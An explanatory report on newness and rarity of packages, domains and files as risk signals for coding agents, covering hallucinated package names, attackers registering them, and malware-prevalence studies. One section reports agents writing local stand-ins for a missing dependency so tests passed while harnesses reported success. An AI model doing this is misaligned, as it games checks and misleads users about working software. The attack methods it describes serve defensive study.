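# Newness and rarity as risk signals for the actions of AI agents

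## What are newness and rarity signals, and what could they say about an agent's action?

Newness and rarity signals are facts about how long an item has existed and how many people or machines have it. For example, an AI agent writing a program might be about to install a package (a bundle of ready-made code from a public store) that is three days old and has forty downloads. Both numbers describe the package's history rather than its code, and the agent could look them up in a second before running anything.

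Security companies used newness and rarity to judge program files long before AI agents existed. Seshadri (2009) described a reputation system at Symantec, the antivirus company, that scored a file by its prevalence, age, origin and the kind of people who used it, without considering its contents. Whether the same approach suits an agent depends on what is new or rare and on how common harm is overall.

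### What an agent installs, opens and calls

An agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) calls that program a harness. It sends the model the task, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the results until the task ends. The commands can install software, open web pages or call an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from others. For example, a weather service's API takes the name of a city and returns a forecast, and a bank's might take an order to pay someone.

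A package that a program relies on is called a dependency. Packages usually have dependencies of their own, so one install command can bring in a lot of code that nobody chose. Packages are stored in registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where publishing is easy. *AgentHub* (2025) contrasts the light checks at npm and PyPI with the strict manual review at Apple's App Store. The presence of a three-day-old package on npm is therefore weak evidence that anyone has examined it.

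A domain is a readable name, such as example.com, that the internet's naming system translates into a server's numerical address. People buy domains from sellers called registrars (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025, *INFERMAL*). The organisation that runs an ending such as .com is also called a registry, specifically a domain registry. Web pages and most public APIs are reached through a domain, so an agent that uses one relies on whoever controls its domain.

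Coding agents often make choices about packages. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 33,596 code changes that agents had proposed to popular open-source projects. They found 53,277 dependency edits, 45% of which added a dependency. Agents seem to check little before installing. Shan ran 1,920 sessions in which an assistant had to install research software, and recorded whether it first opened a signature or other published evidence of origin. The assistant did so in 9 sessions, and it never ran a command to verify what it had opened. Age and downloads are a different kind of evidence from signatures, but the result gives some reason to expect that an agent left to itself will not look up a package's history either.

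### Two kinds of age, a first sighting and two kinds of prevalence

"Three days old" could refer to the name or the release. Name age is the time since someone first registered the package name, domain or tool. Version age is the time since a particular release came out. If maintainers keep updating a package, the gap between the two ages grows every year.

A package can be much older than the version an agent installs, as the attack on axios in March 2026 shows. Axios is a JavaScript package for making web requests. De la Garza, Aubakirova and Lackey (2026), in *Et Tu, Agent?*, say it has over 100 million downloads a week and describe it as a fixture of the last decade of JavaScript programming. On 31 March, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published a malicious version, 1.14.1. Datadog Security Labs reconstructed the timing in *Compromised axios npm package delivers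 cross-platform RAT* (2026), partly from npm's own records, which give every version's publication time. The malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC and carried the "latest" tag, so npm delivered it to anyone who requested axios without naming a version. An agent that ran the ordinary install command at 00:31 would have received a ten-minute-old version of a roughly ten-year-old package.

Security people call this a hijacked release, meaning malicious code released under an established name. The age of the axios name would have raised no alarm, and neither would its download count, which covers all versions of the package together. The malicious code was in a helper package that the new version of axios depended on. At 00:21, the helper's name was about 18 hours old, its harmful version was 22 minutes old, and the domain it contacted for instructions was about eight hours old. An age check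 could have caught the attack in several places if it had looked at the age of each version or checked axios's direct dependencies.

For many items, nobody knows the true creation date, only the date when a particular observer first saw them, and this differs between observers. Microsoft gives security staff the date it first observed a file and a worldwide count of its observations. It also keeps separate figures for each customer organisation. In a sample record in Swimlane's *get file statistics*, Microsoft had first observed the file in May 2018 and counted a worldwide prevalence of 10, while the customer's own prevalence was zero, with no date of first sighting. When Microsoft last observed the file, in 2022, it was old and rare to Microsoft but would have been new to the customer.

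An agent that starts each session without memory has an extreme form of the customer's problem, because everything it encounters is new to it unless the harness or the organisation keeps a log for it.

Prevalence inside an organisation also depends on how far back the count goes. The version that Saban (2023) describes, in a Microsoft product, counts the devices that had the file in the past 30 days, so a program that the accounts department runs every April would look unknown by June. Download counts, the usual stand-in for the prevalence of a package, include downloads by mirrors (automatic copies of a registry), scanners and analysis bots, as Tenable's *Download pumping* points out, so a package with forty downloads may have no users.

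### Why age and popularity might track harm

One reason to expect new or rare things to be riskier is that attackers keep replacing or altering what they use to avoid detection. Once a harmful domain is on a blocklist, network operators stop traffic to it or the registrar takes it down, so attackers constantly need numerous single-use names, as Nosyk and colleagues put it. This would explain why harmful domains tend to be new. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes malware that its makers alter for each victim or small group of victims, so that antivirus programs that look for known bad files do not recognise it. These alterations also make each version rare. *Large scale identification of malicious singleton files* supports this explanation, reporting that many of the malicious files found on exactly one machine come from a much smaller number of malware families.

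This reasoning applies only to things attackers create themselves. Nosyk and colleagues cite a count of over 1.1 million domains that were added to blocklists in the year to April 2023, of which criminals had deliberately registered 725,000. The remaining domains, roughly a third, presumably belonged to other people and could have been any age.

The other reason is that each additional user and each additional day gives someone another chance to notice that an item is harmful and get it removed. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025), which summarises an argument by the software engineer William Woodruff, says that people usually spot a bad release of a widely used package within hours. The axios release lasted about three hours. So an item that is old, popular and still available has survived some scrutiny. Age alone is a poor guide to how much, because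 a package that has sat untouched for three years with forty downloads has had hardly any. Scanners make a download count useless as a count of users, but they do add some scrutiny because they inspect what they download.

Neither reason implies that most new or rare things are harmful. Every legitimate package was new once, and a legitimate file can be unique to one machine for technical reasons. Chau and colleagues give the example of programs for Microsoft's .NET system, which the computer finishes compiling at installation or first launch, with slightly different results on different machines. How much suspicion a new and rare item deserves depends on what proportion of such items are harmful.

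### From a signal to a probability

The base rate is the share of items that are harmful before anyone considers a signal. It is high for new domains. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) counted nearly 85 million new domains in 2025 under generic endings such as .com, and by mid-May 2026, 8.5 million of them, or 10%, were on blocklists. Interisle thinks the real figure may be closer to 20%, because more listings will follow and blocklists miss some domains. The same undercount affects any measurement of new things, because investigators have had the least time to label the newest items.

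Four further quantities describe how well a signal works:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the signal flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate, that is, how many times more often the signal appears on harmful items than on harmless ones.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

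Precision is what someone with a flagged package in front of them wants to know, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the signal. Bayes' rule connects them. In the form that Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, presents, it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the ratio of harmful items to harmless ones, so one harmful item for every four harmless ones gives odds of 1:4, or a probability of 1 in 5. The prior odds are the odds before the signal appears, and the posterior odds are the odds after it appears.

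In an invented example, a registry holds 100,000 packages, of which 100 are harmful, so the prior odds are 100:99,900, or 1:999. A rule flags any package that is less than a week old and has fewer than a hundred downloads. It flags 80 of the harmful packages (80% recall) and 4,995 of the harmless ones (a 5% false-positive rate). The likelihood ratio is 80% / 5% = 16, so the posterior odds are 16:999, or about 1:62. This means a flagged package has a 1.6% probability of being harmful. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 80 of the 5,075 flagged packages are harmful.

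The flag multiplies the odds of harm by sixteen, which makes it a strong signal by most standards, but more than 98% of the flagged packages are still harmless. People who argue about such rules often consider only one of these facts. If the prior odds were 1:9, roughly equivalent to Interisle's 10%, the same likelihood ratio would give posterior odds of 16:9, or a 64% probability of harm.

People can easily misuse the rule by counting the same evidence twice. A three-day-old package nearly always has few downloads because few people have had time to find it, so someone who multiplies by one ratio for "new" and another for "rare" will end up far too suspicious. The invented rule avoids this by treating the combination as a single signal.

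### Counting items and counting encounters

The example counted each package once, however many people installed it. Counting encounters instead, so that every install, download or visit counts separately, can give a very different result.

In Chau and colleagues' data, Symantec's volunteers reported about 903 million distinct files. Around 850 million of those, or 94%, were singletons, meaning that only one machine had reported them. The data also contain some 37 billion pairings of a file with a machine that had it. Each singleton appears in just one pairing, so singletons make up only about 2% of the total. (The true share is lower still, because the researchers stored no more than 200,000 machines for any one file.) So although most distinct files are singletons, a file picked at random from somebody's computer is almost certainly not one.

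Now suppose, still with invented numbers, that users install packages from the registry 10 million times in a month. Each flagged package gets 40 installs. The 20 harmful packages that the rule missed are hijacked releases of popular packages, and each gets 5,000 installs before anyone removes it.

| | Counting packages | Counting installs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 80 | 3,200 |
| Harmful and missed | 20 | 100,000 |
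| Harmless and flagged | 4,995 | 199,800 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 94,905 | 9,697,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 3.1% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 2.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 1.5 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The rule catches four-fifths of the harmful packages but only about 3% of the harmful installs. Precision is the same by either count only because every flagged package in the example gets the same number of installs. Real proportions will differ, and the invented ones can't show whether recall in a real registry would be higher by package or by install. But a recall figure means little unless the reader knows what was counted, such as packages or installs.

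Trend Micro's *exploring the long tail* counted by machine and found that more than 69% of machines had downloaded at least one file that nobody could label as good or bad. Such files can reach most computers even if they make up a small part of each computer's contents.

A registry that wants to clear out malware has to assess packages, whereas an agent about to run an install command has to assess a single install. The relevant prior for the agent is therefore how often installs like this one are malicious. A package the user asked for by name is probably safer than one the agent found through instructions on a stranger's web page, even if both are the same age and have forty downloads.

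### What an agent can do with the answer

The most obvious response to a new or rare action is to block it, and there is a precedent in Windows. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* describes a rule that stops a program file from running unless it meets a prevalence or age criterion or is on a trusted list. The rule's gentler settings include audit mode, which only records what the rule would have stopped, and warn mode, which lets the user override the block for 24 hours at a time.

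An agent, or the harness around it, has five options with the three-day-old package:

- **Allow** the install, perhaps with a note in a log.
- **Isolate** it, by running the package somewhere it can do little damage. Shan's sessions each ran in a fresh container, a sealed-off environment with no network access that the researcher discarded afterwards. Isolation has its own price: of the 1,779 install commands that ran there, 1,214 failed, nearly all because the container could not fetch the dependencies.
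- **Delay** it. A cooldown refuses any release younger than a set age; *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) mentions seven days as a typical setting. Waiting also improves the evidence, since other people have that time to find the problem.
- **Ask a person**. This works only as well as the person's attention. In half of Shan's sessions the harness had to request approval for each command, and a script granted all 4,498 requests. Having to ask did not make the models check more, and how often a human would have refused remains untested.
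- **Block** it, and find another package or write the code from scratch.

The right choice among these at a 1.6% chance of harm depends on what the package could reach and what would be lost if the agent refused. The agent could reasonably go ahead in an empty container, but 1.6% is a large risk on a laptop that holds the passwords to a company's servers.

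## How often do AI agents choose things that are new, rare or non-existent?

Language models regularly name packages and web addresses that do not exist, which researchers call hallucination. These invented names matter for newness signals because an attacker can exploit the mistake by registering one, and the resulting package or domain starts out new. When a model picks something real, it usually picks something well known.

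### Invented package names

The usual baseline for how often models invent package names comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. One set was popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other from descriptions of the most downloaded packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names from any install commands and also asked the model that had written each sample which packages it needed. They then compared the names with full lists of the packages on PyPI and npm. The commercial models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT, invented 5.2% of the names on average, while open models, which anyone can download and run, invented 21.7%.

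Slopsquatting, or registering a name that a model has invented, is useful to an attacker only if models repeat the name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can therefore collect many of these names by giving the same model the same prompts. Newer models also repeat invented names. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) tested invented names for skills, which are downloadable instructions and code for agents, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the name it invented most often in 7.8 out of ten runs on average.

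Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming tasks to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned were invented, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented name. GPT-4 Turbo, the best commercial model in the earlier study, had scored 3.6%, so the best rate had barely changed, while the best open models had caught up with the commercial ones. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from the install commands and import lines in the code, whereas most of the names in the earlier study came from asking the models for a list.

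Small models that people run on their own computers still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named.

Churilov's five models invented 2,282 distinct package names, including 104 that every model produced. These shared names are less than 5% of the total but account for 42% of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363), which makes them the obvious ones for an attacker to register. The registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of them. After Churilov disclosed an earlier, longer list, PyPI's security team replied that outsiders could register only 41 of the Python names on it.

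In November 2026, about six months after the runs, Churilov checked whether the 2,282 names had been registered and found that 25 had. One of those packages had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and nobody has inspected the other 22. The list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time. The names on it attracted no more registrations than the others, but the study was too small to detect anything except a large effect.

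These figures allow a crude estimate of the danger. If 5% of mentions are invented, and one invented name in 2,282 becomes known malware within six months, then about one package mention in 46,000 would lead to malware. If all 25 registered packages were malicious, the rate would be one in 1,800. Both estimates assume that every invented name is equally common, but an attacker who registered the most common ones would reach far more people. They also leave out malicious packages that already existed when the models named them. Churilov found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

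### From a wrong name to an installed package

In both of the larger studies, a model wrote code that nobody ran. An agent also runs the install command, and if nobody has registered the package name, the registry returns an error and nothing is installed.

In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), researchers made one of a project's required packages unavailable, and agents built on four different models nearly always wrote a local stand-in for it. The project's tests then passed without the missing functions, and the agents' harnesses reported success. The package was real, but an agent might well do the same when it gets the same error for an invented name. The stand-in leaves the user with software that doesn't work as reported, though it carries no malware.

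An agent can also look up a package before using its name, which should reduce the number of invented names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* found that retrieving relevant information before the model answered cut the rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Frontier agents with web access may do much better. Nobody appears to have measured how often a current agent, working normally with its tools, tries to install a package that doesn't exist. The nearest available figure is Churilov's 3.6–5.0%, which is probably too high for an agent that checks whether a package exists.

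Two invented package names are known to have drawn downloads once somebody registered them. The first is huggingface-cli. The AI company Hugging Face has a real command-line tool of that name, but it comes in a package called huggingface_hub. Models kept generating instructions to install huggingface-cli instead, which did not exist on PyPI. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the missing name, and another called blabladsa123 to show how many downloads came from scanners. In three months huggingface-cli received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado counts as authentic.

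It is unclear how many of those downloads came from a model's advice. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and says their cause is uncertain. Some people probably guessed the name, since anyone who runs a tool by typing "huggingface-cli" might expect the package to be called that. Others followed written instructions. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that the setup guide for a research project at the Chinese technology company Alibaba included instructions to install the fake package.

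The second name, react-codeshift, has a clearer connection to agents. It blends the names of two real JavaScript packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced it to a single upload of 47 skills written by a language model in October 2025. At least two of the skills told agents to run react-codeshift through npx, a command that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. People copied the skills, and by the time Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, 237 code repositories contained the instruction.

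Eriksen's package got about 74 downloads on its first day, a normal number from mirrors and scanners. Most packages that nobody wants then drop to zero, but this one kept getting between one and four downloads a day, for a total of 12 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but people following the same instructions would produce the same downloads. The case is therefore weak evidence of how many agents acted on the invented name, though it is good evidence that such a name can spread without anyone checking it.

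People also point each other to packages that do not exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes how a command in the official documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, referred to a package nobody had published. Nobody seems to have counted how often human programmers make this mistake, so we cannot tell whether models do it more often.

### Invented web addresses

Models invent domains as well. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the largest study of this so far, *Phantom Squatting*, in June 2026. The team wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands and gave them to two small, cheap models from 2025. A typical prompt asked for a particular company's billing portal. The models returned 2.1 million distinct addresses, of which 37% led nowhere. Threat-intelligence systems had already marked 0.61% as malicious.

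Unit 42 designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, for instance by asking about services that might not exist and letting the model accept the premise, so the 37% figure is not an error rate for ordinary use. Larger models might also do better on the same prompts.

Unit 42 says an attacker could buy about 250,000 invented domains, but this seems inconsistent with its other figures. It reports that only 10.8% of the 809,455 dead addresses, or about 88,000, used a main domain that nobody had registered. The rest were missing pages or subdomains on domains that already had owners, so an outsider couldn't buy them. Since each address has one main domain, at most about 88,000 domains should be for sale, which would still give an attacker plenty to choose from.

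The team then monitored whether anyone registered the invented domains. In five cases, someone registered one between 23 and 51 days after the models first produced it, and used it for phishing or malware. In the clearest case, the domain imitated a postal service's online marketplace. The models produced it on 8 March 2026, and an attacker registered it on 31 March with a phishing site already prepared.

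Unit 42 concludes that attackers are exploiting domain names that models invent. The cases fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that models and criminals think of the same natural-sounding names. Phishers favoured brand names followed by "-login" long before language models existed. In a sixth case the criminal came first, registering a fake domain for a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before the models came up with it. Unit 42 recovered files showing that the postal attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant, but it reports no evidence that the attacker got the domain from a model, or that any agent visited one of these sites.

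If an agent makes up an address that a criminal happens to own, it will fetch whatever the criminal put there, however the criminal chose the address. Unit 42 found that malicious content often appeared within hours of registration, too soon for blocklists to include the domain. A domain's age is available from the first day, so an agent could use it to detect risky domains that blocklists don't yet include. Age would have been less help with the site that imitated the bank, which was still in use nearly a year after registration.

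### Which checks catch an invented name

Many tools that look for typosquatting compare a package's name with those of popular packages and flag it if the names are nearly identical. They usually measure this by edit distance, the number of single characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into the other. This catches "reqeusts" in place of "requests" but misses react-codeshift, which is five edits from react-codemod and six from jscodeshift.

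Most invented package names, like react-codeshift, are not close misspellings of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues compared 76,489 invented Python names with their nearest real neighbours and found that only 13.4% were within two edits. Nearly half were six or more edits away. Models usually invent names by combining plausible words, so there is often no similar real name for the tool to find.

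Of the 104 names that Churilov's models shared, 54 are a single edit from some registered package, and 81 are within two edits. This closeness may be chance, because PyPI had about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million in July 2026, and with that many names, a short name often resembles another. Similarity is worth checking against a short list of popular packages, but checking it against a whole registry gives very little information.

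Checking whether a package name exists in the registry is a better way to detect invented names, and the package manager does this automatically at every install. But as Spracklen and colleagues point out, the check passes once an attacker registers the invented name, which is when installing it becomes dangerous.

An age check can still flag a made-up package name after an attacker registers it. The day after registration, the package is one day old, however natural its name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) applies a stricter version of this idea, counting a package as hallucinated if someone first registered its name after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which the model's training data ends. The model can't have learned about a package that did not yet exist, so it must have made up the name.

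An agent's harness could apply the same test whenever a package name comes from the model's memory. For a model with a cutoff in January 2026, a package first registered in March 2026 would fail for as long as people used that model. An attacker could get past a seven-day or thirty-day limit by waiting, but not past a fixed date. A model with a later cutoff would be exposed again, since the attacker's package might by then be in its training data.

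The test doesn't apply when the agent found the name in a web page, a skill or the user's request, because these can mention things newer than the model. It might still help to compare the dates of the package and the instructions that mention it, since instructions older than the package deserve some suspicion. For example, the skills that mentioned react-codeshift dated from October 2025, but the package dated from January 2026. No tool appears to make this comparison.

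Checking that a package exists and isn't new won't catch an old package that is the wrong one. For example, huggingface-cli would pass both checks today even if its 2023 owner had been malicious and had waited to attack. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of the 823 package names the models produced. Half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI. The other half existed, but a classifier flagged them because their metadata looked suspicious. Several of these were short forms of well-known projects, such as "skimage" for scikit-image, whose code people import under the short name. Suspicious metadata doesn't prove that a package is harmful, and at least one flagged name may be a genuine Mozilla project.

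### What agents choose among real packages

The evidence mostly suggests that agents prefer well-known packages to obscure ones, so warnings about rarity probably wouldn't interrupt them constantly. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without saying which libraries to use (ready-made code, usually distributed as packages). Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries across all the tasks. The models often used well-known libraries unnecessarily. NumPy, a very widely used library for numerical work, appeared in at least one response to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The models also preferred established libraries to rivals that were growing faster. The models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

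Newer agents show a similar pattern with more exceptions. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests such as "add user authentication" and recorded which tool it picked. It mostly chose from a small set of familiar products, including GitHub Actions for automated testing and release (94% of picks) and Stripe for payments (91%). One exception was Redux, a long-established JavaScript library, which was never the agent's first choice. It usually picked Zustand, a lighter rival, instead.

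Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up with a newer model, found some newer tools displacing older ones. It also found that Claude Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of using outside tools in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same requests. When asked to add caching (keeping recent results so that a program need not recompute them), Fable 5 wrote its own version more than half the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. When an agent writes its own code, there is no package to check, so this trend would reduce the number of installs to check under a newness rule.

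Both of those studies used common web-development requests, for which well-known tools exist, but real projects are more varied. Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* and found 3,988 different outside libraries. The most common were well known, such as React and pytest. Many of the less common ones could be obscure, but Twist and Zhang did not record downloads or age, and many of the libraries may already have been part of the projects.

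Even the number of packages that agents add is uncertain. Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency, with 2,128 additions in total. Singla and colleagues drew on the same collection of changes, but their figures imply roughly 24,000 additions. They covered more programming languages, but that seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap, so the two teams probably defined an addition differently.

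Singla and colleagues also made the most direct comparison with people. Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases and humans in 1.64%, mostly when a fixed version was already available, so the agents' extra mistakes seem to involve outdated releases more than new ones. The comparison is limited because the agents and humans did different tasks, and it covered only versions. No published study appears to have given agents and people the same tasks and compared the age or download counts of the packages they chose. The claim that agents choose things few humans use is therefore untested for real packages, and the indirect evidence that exists is against it.

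If agents do mostly choose well-known packages, a rule that flags new and rare ones would flag only a small share of harmless installs, so a flag would be stronger evidence of risk. This reasoning covers only the packages that an agent picks directly, because some of their dependencies may be obscure.

### Agents as publishers

Agents can write and publish packages as well as install them. If they publish a lot of harmless ones, newness will become a weaker signal. In the invented registry from the previous section, a rule flagged 80 harmful packages and 4,995 harmless ones. If agents doubled the number of new harmless packages, the rule would flag 9,990 of them along with the same 80 harmful ones, and its precision would fall from 1.6% to 0.8%. But attackers have agents too, and if the number of harmful packages also doubled, precision would stay at 1.6%.

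The registry figures don't show which is happening. PyPI grew by about 50%, from about 573,000 packages according to Spracklen and colleagues, whose paper was last revised in March 2025, to about 857,000 by Churilov's count in July 2026. AI may have contributed to that growth. For npm, the same sources give 5.1 million and then 4.2 million, but the apparent fall probably reflects different ways of counting. Neither source records whether a person or an agent published a package, or how many of the new packages are harmful. The share of new packages that come from agents, and their effect on the base rate, have not been measured.

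## Are rare files more likely to be malware?

On Windows computers, a program file that exists on a single machine is about as likely to be malware as a more common one, because most harmless files also exist on a single machine. Rarity is better evidence of malware when somebody has just downloaded the file from the web, especially if it has no publisher's signature and comes from a site that few people use. Most of what is known comes from four studies of data that Microsoft, Google, Trend Micro and Symantec collected between 2010 and 2015. Newer figures exist, but nobody seems to have repeated the central measurements.

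### Most program files exist on one machine

*A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence* (Jonas, Herley and colleagues, 2011) used reports from 20.7 million computers whose owners had run a Microsoft tool to check whether they could upgrade to Windows 7. The tool sent Microsoft a hash of each installed program's main files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Over 13 months the computers reported 36.9 million distinct files, and half of them, about 18 million, appeared on only one computer.

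A bigger sample would not have fixed this. After five weeks and six million computers, each new computer was still adding about 1.6 files that no earlier one had reported, and the figure hardly moved for the rest of the study. The researchers also estimated how many unseen files they would find if they doubled the number of computers, using a formula that statisticians devised for counting undiscovered species:

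new files ≈ N₁ − N₂ + N₃ − N₄ + …

Here N₁ is the number of files that appeared on exactly one computer, N₂ the number that appeared on exactly two, and so on. The first three counts were roughly 18, 5 and 2 million, so the first three terms give 18 − 5 + 2 = 15 million. The full sum was 14.1 million. So nobody could have compiled a complete list of harmless Windows programs, and a rule that allowed only known files would have kept blocking legitimate ones.

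In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (2017), Li, Roundy and colleagues found an even larger share of singletons in data from 100 million computers used by Symantec's customers. Singletons made up 81% of program files in 2012 and 89% in 2015. Microsoft's figure was lower, at 50%, probably because its tool ignored libraries (files of shared code), which are often unique.

At any given moment, the share of files in Symantec's data that were on only one machine was even higher, at 94%, because some of those files would later reach other machines. Security software has to judge a file when it first encounters it, so the 94% figure is the relevant one.

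### Why harmless files are unique, and malicious ones too

Local compilation by .NET was the largest source of harmless singletons in Symantec's data. Web servers add many more, because Microsoft's framework for web pages generates at least one library for every page that uses .NET code. Some companies embed a serial number or licence key in the program, so every customer's copy has a different hash. Others run their programs through tools that rewrite the code to make it harder to copy or reverse-engineer. An interrupted download can also look like a new file, because it leaves a fragment with its own hash.

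Li and colleagues also mention machines that rebuild and test software every day. Coding agents produce singletons for the same reason. Whenever an agent compiles a program it has just written, it creates a file that exists nowhere else, so a strict rule against singletons would stop the agent from running that program.

Obscure companies are not the main source of unique files. In Jonas and colleagues' data, Microsoft had produced 7.9% of all files but 9.2% of the unique ones, and Symantec had produced 5.6% of all files but 7.1% of the unique ones. The researchers also installed two minor versions of Google Chrome released ten days apart. Each version's folder contained 64 files with the same names and sizes, but 63 of them had a different hash in the later version.

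Singletons are concentrated on a minority of machines. In the Microsoft study, 77.5% of computers had none, while one had 1,528. Li and colleagues found that programming tools such as Visual Studio were among the strongest predictors of harmless singletons on a machine. A rule that blocked singletons would therefore not affect most people, but it would constantly interrupt software developers.

Malware is unique for different reasons. Many attackers alter files for each victim to avoid detection. They also compress or encrypt their programs to hinder analysis, which changes the hash as a side effect. This variation makes it harder for investigators to tell how far an attack has spread or who is behind it. Li and colleagues found that 75% of known malware files were singletons in 2012 and 86% in 2015.

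Only some attackers work this way. In the Symantec data, 31% of 800 malware families spread only as singletons, and these families accounted for more than 80% of the malicious singletons. Another 60% produced no singletons, so a rule against singletons would never have caught them.

### What blocking every singleton would achieve

Li and colleagues counted 80 harmless singletons for every malicious one. A rule that blocked every singleton would have a precision of 1/81, or about 1.2%.

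In 2015, learning that a file was a singleton would have very slightly lowered the odds that it was malware. Blocking singletons would have caught 86% of known malware but also blocked about 89% of harmless files, which gives a likelihood ratio of 86/89, or 0.97. (The 89% is the share for all files, but so few were malicious that the share for harmless ones is nearly the same.) The same figures suggest that around 1.6% of the non-singletons were malicious, compared with 1.2% of the singletons. A precision of 1.2% could still be useful if the base rate were much lower, as with the invented package rule earlier, which multiplied the odds of harm by sixteen.

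That small difference may not be real. Antivirus companies find it easier to label a file they have seen in several places, so "known malware" probably contains too few singletons. Correcting for this would not help the rule much, because even if every malicious file were a singleton, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.89, or about 1.12.

The Microsoft data also suggest that few rare files are malware. Jonas and colleagues compared their list with Microsoft's antivirus records and argued that at least 99.5% of the files were not malware. Since half the files were singletons, no more than 1% of the singletons could have been malicious, even if all the malware was among them. The researchers rejected blocking files for rarity alone, partly because 22.5% of computers had at least one singleton and nobody knew what blocking them would break. Microsoft's later Windows rule uses a file's age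 and a trusted list as well as its rarity.

Li and colleagues built a better filter by adding other evidence in three steps. Their system first used the other software on a machine to predict whether the machine would have many harmless singletons. It then cleared files whose names, locations and sizes closely matched those of typical harmless singletons, allowing looser matches on machines predicted to have many. Finally, a classifier examined features of the remaining files, including their names, internal structure and the Windows functions they used.

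The researchers tested the system on 200,000 malicious and 16 million harmless singletons. It caught 92.1% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. It therefore flagged about 184,000 malicious files and 224,000 harmless ones, a precision of 45%. The likelihood ratio is 92.1/1.4, or about 66.

This calculation depends on which harmless files the 1.4% refers to. I think 45% is the better estimate of precision, because the paper's results section presents 92.1% and 1.4% as the performance of the whole system and gives separate figures for the classifier on its own (83% recall at a 1% false-positive rate). However, the abstract applies the result to "remaining" malicious singletons, which could mean those left after the system had cleared the obvious harmless files. At the settings the researchers used for training, only about nine harmless files remained for each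 malicious one, and a 1.4% error rate among those would give a precision of 88%. The 45% estimate may still be optimistic, because the test used only files that Symantec could label with high confidence.

Precision rose from 1.2% to 45% because the system looked at what the files contained and where they came from. An agent that finds an unfamiliar program file would learn more from scanning it, or from checking whether a compiler on the same machine had just produced it, than from counting how many other machines had it.

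### Counting encounters instead of files

The likelihood ratio of 0.97 comes from counting each distinct file once. Singletons make up a much smaller share if we count every pairing of a file with a computer. That share was 2% in Chau and colleagues' data. It was only about 0.1% in the Microsoft study, because the computers reported an average of 756 files each, or around 15.6 billion pairings in total.

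Each singleton is encountered exactly once, so its chance of being malicious is 1.2% whether we count files or encounters. But when we count encounters, the other files are mostly copies of Windows components and popular programs, which are very safe. Rarity might therefore be a warning sign by that count.

Whether a rare file is more likely to be malware depends on how widely the more common malware spreads, which none of the four studies reports. Suppose that 86 of every 100 malicious files are singletons, each found on one machine, and the other 14 reach 50 machines each. Singletons would then make up 86 of 786 malware encounters, or 11%. If they make up 2% of harmless encounters, the likelihood ratio is about 5. If the 14 common files reach 500 machines each, singletons fall to 1.2% of malware encounters and the ratio drops to about 0.6, so a singleton would be less likely to be malware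 than a more common file.

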